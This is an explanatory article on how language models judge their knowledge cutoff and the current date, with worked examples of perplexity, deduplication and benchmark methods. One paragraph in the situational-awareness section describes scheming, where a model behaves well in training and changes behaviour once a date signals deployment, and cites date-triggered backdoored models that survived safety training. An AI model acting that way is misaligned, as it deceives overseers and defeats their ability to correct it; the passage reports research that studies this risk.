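# Temporal self-location and knowledge-cutoff awareness in language models

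## Training, cutoffs and what it means for a model to locate itself in time

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns about the world from its training text, which stops at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. People then use the model for months or years. Governments change and new versions of software come out, but the model's weights (the numbers inside it) stay as they were when training finished. Temporal self-location is a model's judgment of when its training data ends, when its developer trained it, and what the date is now. A model that judges these badly may present an outdated fact as current, or dispute a user's true remark about a recent event. There is also a theoretical question, because the end of a model's data is a fact about how the model was made, and it is not obvious how a model could know such a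 fact.

### The stages of training

Developers train models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six models released with their data and code, describes the sequence in unusual detail. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, program code, scientific papers and other documents. The team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and produces a base model, which can continue a document but has had no dedicated training in following instructions.

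Many developers then add a midtraining stage, which continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it to mean any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), on another open family of models, divides base-model training into pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a further stage on 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts that the model can handle.

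Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers, and a developer can easily teach it to give a particular name or cutoff when asked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The order of the two stages varies. In its documentation for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA (2026) puts supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and then fine-tuned that model.

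A developer can use text with different cutoff dates at different stages of training. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA gives a cutoff of September 2025 for the pretraining data and May 2026 for the post-training data, and it released the model in August 2026. For an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's *Model Overview* gives 25 June 2025 and 28 November 2025, respectively. Sources within a single model's pretraining data can also have different dates. NVIDIA's list of sources for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning dates one English web crawl to 8 April 2025, a multilingual crawl to 1 May and a second English crawl to 2 October.

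A late end date for training data can also overstate how recent a model's knowledge is, because much training text now comes from other models. About 10 trillion of the training tokens for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic in this sense, and NVIDIA had existing models write step-by-step solutions for its post-training. Adding a mathematics solution that a model wrote in May 2026 moves the end of the data to May 2026 but adds no news from that month.

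### Dates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer gathers web text until 31 March 2025, pretrains a model on it over the spring and summer, finishes the fine-tuning examples on 30 September and releases the model on 1 December 2025. The developer's web page lists the knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Outside researchers test the model on dated news and find that its answers are accurate for events up to about November 2024. When someone asks the model for its cutoff, it outputs "June 2024". On 10 May 2027, a user starts a conversation with it. Someone who asks how up to date the model is could be given any of six dates, from June 2024 to the day of release.

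| Date in the invented case | What it is | How the model could come by it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Self-reported cutoff: the date the model gives when asked | It is the model's own output, right or wrong |
| November 2024 | Effective cutoff: the date to which its measured knowledge of a topic corresponds | By inference from what it knows |
| January 2025 | Reported cutoff: the date the developer publishes | From the developer, in fine-tuning or in the prompt |
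| 31 March 2025 | End of pretraining data | From the developer, by inference, or just possibly from documents about the data |
| 30 September 2025 | End of fine-tuning data | From the developer, or by inference from a few late examples |
| 1 December 2025 | Release date | From the developer, or by inference from the usual delay |
| 10 May 2027 | Date of use | Only from outside, at the time of use |

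The reported cutoff is the most ambiguous of these, since a developer may mean either the end of the training data or the end of dependable knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave both dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a "training data cutoff" of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, defined as the date through which its knowledge was most extensive and reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same reliable cutoff, but its training data ended in March 2025, so the gap between the two dates varies by model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) gives a single knowledge cutoff of May 2026 on its Transparency Hub, again meaning the reliable cutoff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) adds that the corpus mixes datasets with different cutoffs and that some of the data dates from as late as July 2026. Such a model could defensibly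 give either date as its cutoff, so a researcher grading its answer has to decide which one to count as correct.

From ordinary training text, a model can learn mostly about the cutoffs and release dates of other models, because the web has many announcements of earlier systems but none yet of the model in training. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) speculate about one way a model could learn about its own data. Its corpus might contain a paper and program code that describe how an almost identical earlier corpus was made, including the range of dates for each source. Many documents carry no date, so a model that connected the paper with its own data could predict that data slightly better, and training would favour the connection. They acknowledge that a model may learn the same regularities from the documents themselves before the paper becomes useful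 to it.

A model that can answer questions about the events of 2023 in detail, but hardly any about those of early 2025, has evidence of where its knowledge ends, provided it can distinguish recall from guessing. It can also use past release schedules to estimate when it was released. If earlier models came out six months to a year after their training data ended, it probably did too.

Unlike the training cutoff, the date of use varies between conversations, so training can't fix it in the weights. It has to come from the developer through the system prompt (text placed before the user's message), from a passing mention by the user, or from a tool such as a clock or a web search. Without any of these, a model can only estimate the date.

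### Three questions

A model's knowledge cutoff, its training dates and the current date are separate things, though people tend to conflate them in conversation. Training spans a period of time. NVIDIA, for example, dates Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from December 2025 to May 2026, a period that begins some months after the stated end of the model's pretraining data.

A model can be right about the current date and wrong about its own training cutoff, or the reverse. Suppose the invented model, whose data ends in March 2025, is used in May 2027 with the date in its system prompt. A user asks how old a person born in January 1990 is, and the model correctly answers 37. The user then asks about an event of September 2024. The model declines, replying that its knowledge ends in June 2024, although the event is in its data and it could have answered. Now suppose a second model has the same data and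 was trained to state its cutoff accurately, but its prompt contains no date. It correctly says that its data ends in March 2025, but gives the person's age as 35 because it treats the last month of its data as the present.

The three answers constrain one another. The pretraining data must end before pretraining does, training must end before release, and the public cannot use a model before its release, so the end of the data gives only the earliest possible value for today's date. A sensible estimate is well after it. In the invented case, eight months pass between the end of the pretraining data and the release. If people then use the model evenly over two years, the average conversation takes place twenty months after the data ends, around the start of December 2026. A model that knew its cutoff exactly and had no other clue would do better to guess late 2026 than early 2025. To make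 that guess, it would need to know that people use models long after their cutoffs and to apply that fact to its own case.

### Situational awareness and self-locating knowledge

This last step, from a fact about models to a fact about oneself, is central to Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness. They call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, from training through testing to deployment, if it can recognise which of these stages it is in, and if its knowledge of both is self-locating. Their paper also tests how models act on facts that appeared only in their training data.

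They explain the third condition with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He knows several facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that the story may be about him. A language model could make a similar mistake about time. It might write a competent essay on why language models have outdated knowledge, then give the year of its cutoff as the current year in its next reply.

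An appendix to the same paper makes the definition testable. A model M knows a proposition φ if M(x) = "Yes" for every string x that means "Is φ true?". The authors recognise that this standard is strict, because real models answer some wordings incorrectly. A model does not know its cutoff by this standard if it gives the right date when asked plainly but a different date when the question is paraphrased. In the appendix, the third condition requires the model to produce a certain output whenever its knowledge about itself implies that this output is the best one. A model that states its cutoff correctly but ignores it when working out someone's age would therefore fail the third condition.

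A model's knowledge about itself might come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pretraining supplies papers and code about language models, but it rewards predicting human documents and does not directly reward accurate self-description. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does, but it uses far less data. Berglund and colleagues left open which would matter more, and in 2023 they thought that base models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had weak situational awareness at best. They also conjectured that the hypothesis "I am a language model of a certain kind" would neatly explain why most of a model's documents come from online sources of the 2020s, a tiny and unrepresentative sample of everything ever written.

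In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a more graded notion of situational awareness, which they credit to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They define it as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the model itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge to choose what to do. This skill ranges from basic to advanced, behavioural tests can measure it, and it implies nothing about consciousness. A model can have some of it while falling well short of Berglund and colleagues' three conditions.

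Ngo and colleagues ran a small test of whether GPT-4 could use its knowledge cutoff. They gave the March 2023 version the opening paragraphs of ten CNN articles and asked whether each could be part of its pretraining data. GPT-4 correctly answered yes for the articles from 2020 and no for those from 2023, citing its September 2021 cutoff as the reason. Random guessing would get all ten right once in 1,024 tries on average. When all dates were removed from the articles, GPT-4 gave six correct answers, three ambiguous ones and one wrong one. Some of the correct answers relied on clues such as a person who had held a different job before the cutoff. None of the articles came from the months around the cutoff, so the test shows only a coarse sorting into before and after. Ngo and colleagues also note that OpenAI may have put the cutoff date into the prompt or the fine-tuning data. They still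 count the result as situational awareness because GPT-4 used the date to reach a conclusion rather than just repeating it. That seems fair under their definition, but it leaves open whether a model could find its cutoff unaided.

People who study scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, care about temporal self-location because such a model would need to know when it could start pursuing those aims. Ngo and colleagues argue that good behaviour during training would protect the model's aims from correction and lead to its release. The model would benefit from changing its behaviour only once training and testing were over, and the date is one of the more obvious signals of that. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments by Evan Hubinger and others (2024), who deliberately trained models to behave well when the prompt indicated one calendar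 date and badly when it indicated another. They found that in the largest models the behaviour often survived safety training. A model that knows its cutoff may still not know its stage of development. The GPT-4 test concerned only pretraining data, and fine-tuning can use newer text. For example, an article from January 2026 falls after the pretraining cutoff of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning but four months before the cutoff of its post-training data, so that model could not tell from the article's date whether training was over.

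## Evidence from open training data: why knowledge ends earlier than the stated date

In the invented case above, the model's answers were accurate up to November 2024, although its data ran to March 2025. Real gaps are often much larger. To explain a gap, researchers have to examine the training text, which most developers keep secret. A few groups publish theirs, and *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses these open corpora to measure how old a model's knowledge is and to find out why it ends before the stated date.

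### Measuring an effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that resource that most closely matches the model. A model therefore has a separate effective cutoff for each resource, and none of them has to equal the date the developer downloaded the data.

They measure the match by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To find the perplexity of a text, one runs the model over it and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

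PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all N tokens and P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token, on (geometric) average, a one in two chance. The lower the figure, the more familiar the text.

Suppose a Wikipedia page on a football club contains a four-token phrase that ends with the manager's name, and a model gives each of the first three tokens a probability of 1/2. In the 2019 version the name is Novak, which also gets 1/2, so the perplexity is 2. In the 2022 version the name is Silva, which gets only 1/32. The four probabilities multiply to 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On this phrase, the model matches the 2019 version better.

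A single page is a noisy guide, so Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They call this set WIKISPAN. They computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version. Within each month they threw out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the values, because a page sometimes turns into a mere redirect for a month, and averaged the rest. Raw perplexities can't be compared between unrelated models, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

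relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average).

The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff. With only four invented months, the calculation looks like this:

| Version of the pages | Average perplexity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| April 2019 | 10.0 | 0 |
| April 2021 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| April 2023 | 15.0 | 1 |

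The effective cutoff here is April 2019, but the model fits the 2021 pages nearly as well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the curve's low point is not always sharp and recommend reading the curve as a distribution over time. The rescaling also hides how large the differences are, since a curve that hardly changes from month to month still runs from 0 to 1.

The effective cutoff is the date of the version with the lowest perplexity. This is the version that dominates the training data, which need not be the latest one the data covers. If the training text names Novak as manager nine times and Silva once, the model may give Novak a probability of 0.8 and Silva 0.1. The 2019 page then has the lower perplexity, so the effective cutoff is 2019, although the model might still name Silva if asked who took over in 2022.

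### Results for older and newer models

The method gave the expected answer for GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three families of models trained on the Pile, an open collection of 22 datasets. Perplexity dropped noticeably around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The Pile's creators had deliberately included that copy three times.

RedPajama is an open imitation of the first Llama, a model from Meta. Its training data includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia pages as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier. The first Llama had a Wikipedia copy from August 2022, but best matched a date between 2017 and 2020, the years of its web crawls. FalconRW's developers removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from its training data, yet the model still had a clear best match, around January 2020.

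These dates depend little on model size. Pythia models from about 460 million to 12 billion parameters reached their low point at the same date, as did Llama models from 7 to 65 billion. The method also does not need thousands of pages. Results for three models stayed consistent when Cheng and colleagues cut the set to 100 pages, but became erratic at 50.

They also tested news, which accumulates but does not change after publication, using 500 New York Times articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020. Since each article has only one version, the sign of a cutoff is a rise in perplexity once the articles are too new to be in the training data. For models with web data ending in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected. Old copies seem to cause problems mainly where a text has been revised, since a 2017 copy of a 2017 article is still current.

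The gap for Wikipedia was still present two years later. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on five newer base models with a stated cutoff of December 2023. The best matches were between three and just over five years before that cutoff.

| Model | Latest date in the data | Best-matching Wikipedia | Measured by |
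|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia | Wikipedia copy of March 2020 | March 2020 | Cheng and colleagues |
| FalconRW | Web crawl of February 2023 | About January 2020 | Cheng and colleagues |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy of March 2023 | Mid-2019 | Cheng and colleagues |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | van Adrichem and colleagues |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | van Adrichem and colleagues |
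| Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | van Adrichem and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2-1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | van Adrichem and colleagues |

Across 13 models, the perplexity dates differed from the stated cutoff by an average of 2.71 years, while the year at which a model's verbs change tense came much closer. However, perplexity on Wikipedia pages measures the age of a model's Wikipedia text, so a researcher who wants the end date of the whole dataset needs a different method. For GPT-J, the comparison counts the perplexity date of March 2020 as a six-month error because the Pile ends in September 2020, but March 2020 is the exact date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy.

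All the models in the table are small or old by the standards of December 2026. The method also requires the probability a model gives each token, which restricts it to open models, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out. Explaining a result requires the training data as well as open weights. Cheng and colleagues found an early best match for Llama 2 and Mistral and a later one, roughly 2021, for Google's Gemma, but the training data of all three is secret. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, Marone says the team could not verify its findings for closed models as it could for OLMo.

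### Old text in new crawls

To find the cause of the early dates, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data for copies of their Wikipedia pages. The search had four steps:

1. They took the first 512 words of a page, in the version from the date of the model's own Wikipedia copy, as a query, and retrieved the ten best results with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.
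2. They compared each result with every monthly version of the page by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and divided by the length of the result.
3. They accepted a result as a copy of the page if the smallest of these figures was below 0.2.
4. They assigned the copy to the month it most resembled, and split it equally between months that tied.

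If copies in the training data determine which version a model matches, months with many copies should have low perplexity. The results fit this prediction. In the Pile, the number of copies peaked in March 2020. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and perplexity was lowest around the dates of those versions. Counting by short word sequences instead gave similar results. The evidence is a correlation between two curves, and the search may undercount the most-copied pages because it returned at most ten results per page. Still, it is hard to see what else would put the lowest perplexity in mid-2019.

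Most of the old copies came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007 and is the largest ingredient of many training sets. Common Crawl releases its pages in batches called dumps. Each dump is dated by when a crawler downloaded its pages, but the text on those pages can be much older. If a website copied a Wikipedia article in 2017 and never updated it, a 2023 dump can still contain the 2017 text. Such copies also explain the result for FalconRW, whose developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site but not the many other sites that reproduce its articles.

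Much of each new dump therefore comes from web addresses that earlier crawls had already visited. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30–40% of the addresses in the dumps it used, from March 2024 to mid-2025, had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The pages at the other addresses may or may not have changed between visits. Repetition can be even heavier in specialised archives. Removing exact repeats across all crawls reduced *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, from 786 million documents to 111 million.

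Öncel and colleagues also trained models on such dumps. They took six open base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on educational pages from dumps later than each model's cutoff. Then they tested them on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, as one would hope, and five of the six also improved on events before it. The average gains were 0.043 and 0.027 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. They put the second gain down mainly to the return visits, which amount to a revision course in older material. I would not rest much on the figures alone

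OLMo2-7B gained more on true/false questions about the older events (16.7 percentage points) than about the newer ones (12.2), and part of that could come from better handling of the question format.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 Common Crawl dumps in date order, from May 2013 to July 2024, and tested them during training on the names in dated versions of Wikipedia. The models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia after training on dumps from several years later. Those later dumps evidently still contained the relevant information, and Li and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl's copies of Wikipedia may lag behind the live encyclopedia.

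### What deduplication misses and what it removes

Old copies would matter less if each text appeared only once. Developers try to remove repeats, a step called deduplication, but it compares the wording of texts, not their dates. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so both versions stay in the data. Fuzzy deduplication finds documents that share most of their short word sequences, and its success depends on the similarity threshold and on which documents the software compares.

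Cheng and colleagues found failures in all three of the web datasets they examined:

- The data for FalconRW contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty with a long passage that differed only in its footnote numbers.
- C4, a cleaned Common Crawl dump from April 2019, was supposed to contain no three-sentence passage twice. It had two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in spaces and line breaks.
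- RedPajama's web data had the same text about Adam Sandler ten times, word for word.

Such leftovers skew towards older versions because the 2019 version of a Wikipedia article has had years to spread to other sites, while the official 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contributes each article once.

It would be natural to conclude that stricter deduplication makes a model's knowledge more recent. Pythia provides a natural experiment, because its developers trained one set of models on the Pile as it stood and another on a deduplicated Pile. The deduplicated models had an earlier effective cutoff, and the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared. Deduplication had removed the two extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, which had outweighed the older versions scattered through the web data. What counts is the balance between old and new copies, and deduplication can tip it either way. The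 comparison is not perfectly clean, since deduplication changed the rest of the Pile too. (van Adrichem and colleagues list the deduplicated Pythia models at March 2020, but they read that date from a different graph in *Dated Data*, and the direct comparison puts these models earlier.)

Developers also have a good reason to leave repeats in. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a 15-trillion-token dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first deduplicated all the snapshots together, starting with the newest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Models trained on the result did hardly better than models trained on text with no deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately improved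 performance. However, this method means that a page that stays online unchanged can enter the dataset once for every snapshot that includes it, so a page from 2014 has dozens of chances to appear, compared with one for a page from the final month.

Removing repeats across snapshots can also remove updated information. Penedo and colleagues set their software to treat documents that are at least 75% similar as duplicates. Two versions of the football club's page that differ only in the manager's name would easily meet that threshold, and one would be removed. Li and colleagues chose not to deduplicate across months by default because doing so may delete an updated page in which only a few key facts have changed.

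*Olmo 3*, a more recent project, removed 67% of its web pages by exact deduplication across the whole set. It then divided the remaining pages into 32 parts, searched each part for near-copies, and kept the most recently crawled document from each group. This rule should help when a page's owner keeps it up to date, but it will keep an abandoned copy if a crawler visited that copy last. The search also misses near-copies that fall in different parts.

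Like Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, *Olmo 3* has pretraining sources with different end dates. Its web pages run to 31 December 2024, its mathematical web pages to September 2024, its arXiv papers to April 2023, and its copy of Wikipedia to March 2023. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the training tokens, while general web pages supply 76%. If a user asks about a change made to a Wikipedia article in 2024, the model has to rely on information from other websites, which someone who takes "December 2024" as its cutoff would have no reason to expect.

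### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Even if a model has learned a recent fact, it may still answer with an old one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with 20,148 questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a certain office. They built the questions from Wikipedia tables with help from GPT-4, and each question has at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They checked 200 by hand and judged 185 to be correct.

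The questions do not mention a year, so the model's answer shows which year it treats as the present. Zhao and colleagues scored each answer against the correct answer for every year, using F1, a measure of word overlap that gives 100 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 but 55.9 when each answer was scored against whichever year it matched best, so most of its correct answers were out of date.

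A strict score for 2022 treats an answer from 2021 as no better than one from 2003. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a decayed score, which gives partial credit for near misses in time. For an answer â and a target year j,

F_decay(â, j) = max over i of [ F(â, i) × α^|i − j| ],

where i runs over the years from 2000 to 2023, F(â, i) is the F1 score by the answer for year i, and α is 0.8. An answer that was last right in 2019 gets 0.8³, or about half marks, when the target is 2022. One that was last right in 2012 gets about a tenth. Llama 2 scored 34.1 on this measure.

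They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, again without mentioning a date. To avoid teaching it new facts, they picked questions the model already had some chance of answering correctly. They tested it on 9,000 other questions from different Wikipedia pages. The score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a gain of 62%, and the decayed score rose to 40.7.

| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Score by 2022 answers | Decayed score for 2022 | Score by best year |
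|---|---|---|---|
| As pretrained | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| With a prompt naming 2022 and five examples | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |

The model can't have learned the answers to the 9,000 test questions from 5,000 unrelated ones, so it must already have had many of them. Two other figures in the table support this. A prompt that asked for the answer "as of year 2022", with five worked examples, did almost as well as fine-tuning, even though prompting doesn't change the weights. The score by best year hardly moved, which suggests that the model gave about as many answers that had been right at some time, but more of them were recent. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions. When they fine-tuned on answers from randomly chosen years, the model generally did not shift towards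 the present, so practice with the format does not explain the result.

Ordinary assistant training did not have the same effect. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, scored 16.2 for 2022, slightly below the base model.

But unused knowledge is only part of the explanation. A score of 27.9 is still low, and when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model towards different years, it was easiest to align with 2019. They suspect that the most recent facts appear too rarely in the training data, but they could not check because Meta has not released the data for Llama 2. The counts from RedPajama make this plausible, since a fact from the last year before the cutoff has had little time to be repeated.

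A model's unprompted answers are therefore a poor guide to where its data ends. A model that inferred its cutoff from the facts it recalls most readily would put the date too early, which may be one reason self-reported cutoffs tend to be too early. Llama 2's unprompted answers would have suggested a cutoff of 2019, yet a prompt of a few lines brought out much of what it had learned about 2022.

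## Evidence from dated questions: finding where a model's knowledge stops

Researchers can use perplexity to find a cutoff only if they can see the model's token probabilities, but they can ask any model questions about each month's news. If a model answers well up to some month and badly afterwards, that month is its effective cutoff for news. Piotr Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz built *LLMLagBench* on this idea and published results for 35 models in November 2025.

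### Questions that nobody could answer in advance

Pęzik and colleagues started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025 and grouped items from the same day by topic. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected. A DeepSeek model used these stories to draft about 8,400 questions with answers. The researchers checked all of them by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week.

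To qualify, a question had to be unanswerable before the event. A question about the score of Andy Murray's match against Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open qualifies. A question from an April 2022 article about who won the 2021 Grand National does not, because the answer was already a year old. Some qualifying questions can still be guessed. If a question names both players in a tennis semi-final and asks who won, a model with no knowledge of the match is right half the time.

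Each model received the questions with instructions to answer briefly, not speculate, and write "I don't know" if it didn't know. The DeepSeek model compared each answer with the reference answer and gave 2 points for full agreement, 1 for partial agreement and 0 for none. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). It also counted refusals in a separate pass. The grader does make mistakes. For example, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might answer that he was still alive in 2025, and the grader might accept that as reasonable, although he died in March of that year.

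Lucky guesses and grading errors give models a few points even for events they can't know about. One Polish model earned full marks on 20 (7.9%) of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which is too few to hide a large drop in scores there.

### Locating the drop

A model's scores, put in date order, form a noisy series of 0s, 1s and 2s. To find the drops, Pęzik and colleagues use PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that detects changepoints, the places where a series moves from one average level to another. PELT chooses the number of changepoints, m, and their positions so as to minimise

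total cost = Σ C(segment j) + β × m,

where the sum runs over the m + 1 segments between changepoints. C measures how badly a single average describes a segment. For shifts in the average, the usual choice is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the segment's mean. The penalty β is the price of each extra changepoint. Without it, the cheapest solution would be to put every score in a segment of its own.

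Take an invented model with these average scores over nine months: 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2.

| Changepoints | Sum of squared differences | Total cost, β = 0.2 | Total cost, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| After month 6 | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.935 |
| After months 3 and 6 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.06 |

With a penalty of 0.2, the best solution has two changepoints. With three, the penalties alone would bring the total to at least 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5, a changepoint at the smaller drop after month 3 improves the fit by less than the penalty, so only the one after month 6 remains. The algorithm finds the large drop with either penalty, but whether it finds a "partial cutoff" can depend on the penalty chosen.

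Nine scores can be cut into segments in 256 ways, and 1,713 scores in far too many to try. PELT finds the exact minimum without trying them all by moving through the series from left to right. At each point it finds the best way to divide the series so far, reusing the results for earlier points, and permanently drops any earlier point that can no longer be the best place for the latest changepoint.

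PELT also fits flat steps to every series, so it will report one or more dates even if a model's knowledge fades gradually.

### Sharp and gradual endings

The models differ greatly in how their knowledge ends.

| Model | Drops found | Average score in each period | Refusal rate in each period | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 18 November 2024, 1 January 2025 | 1.67 before the first drop | 6.5% at first, 77.0% at the end | November 2024 |
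| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 February 2023, 16 December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% | January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 5.9%, 32.2% | July 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 26 February 2023, 20 May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46.1% in the last | August 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 15 January 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 | 0.4%, 12.6% | August 2024 |

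Grok-4, from xAI, is the simplest case. Its two changepoints are six weeks apart and are part of a single drop in its scores. Its monthly scores on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard were 1.71 for October 2024, 1.25 for November, 1.00 for December and 0.23 for January 2025. The drop fits xAI's reported cutoff of November 2024, although the model's own answer when asked for its cutoff was about a year too early.

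The scores of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, drop ten months before its reported cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues conclude that its reliable knowledge ends there. But the model did not know much about the earlier period either, and its scores declined gradually, averaging 0.79 for 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The 2025 average is roughly what a model could get by guessing, so GPT-OSS-120B apparently knew a little about 2024. September 2023 is the date that best divides this gradual decline into two levels, but some of the model's knowledge is more recent.

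Google's Gemma 3 models share a reported cutoff of August 2024, but the smaller one's final drop comes four months earlier. Cheng and colleagues found that perplexity on Wikipedia gave almost the same date for small and large models in a family. Answering a question is a harder test, because the model must produce the fact rather than just assign it a slightly higher probability. The most recent events typically appear only a few times in the training data, so a small model may fail on them.

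### Eleven models drop in the same fortnight

Many models show a drop long before their reported cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may mark separate stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, might have been initially pretrained on data up to early 2023, then selectively updated until late 2024. This is plausible, since developers do use data with different end dates at different stages.

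But in the paper's results, eleven models from nine developers (AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI) have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. It would be a strange coincidence if nine companies, releasing models more than a year apart, had all ended a stage of training in the same two weeks. A common cause is more likely, and the obvious candidates are the questions and the web.

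The monthly averages on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, each based on about 30 questions, help to separate them:

| Model | Jul 2021 | Aug 2021 | Sep 2021 | Feb 2023 | Mar 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.43 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
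| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1.54 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.91 | 1.71 | 1.82 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.79 |

Most of these models score poorly on questions about August 2021 and recover a month later. No training schedule would leave out only that month, so its questions must be unusually hard. There is a similar dip in March 2023, when Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 lose more than half a point. They regain most of it by May, which they could not do if a stage of their training had ended in February. Gemini 3 Pro, which answers nearly every question in the set correctly, shows no dip in March 2023.

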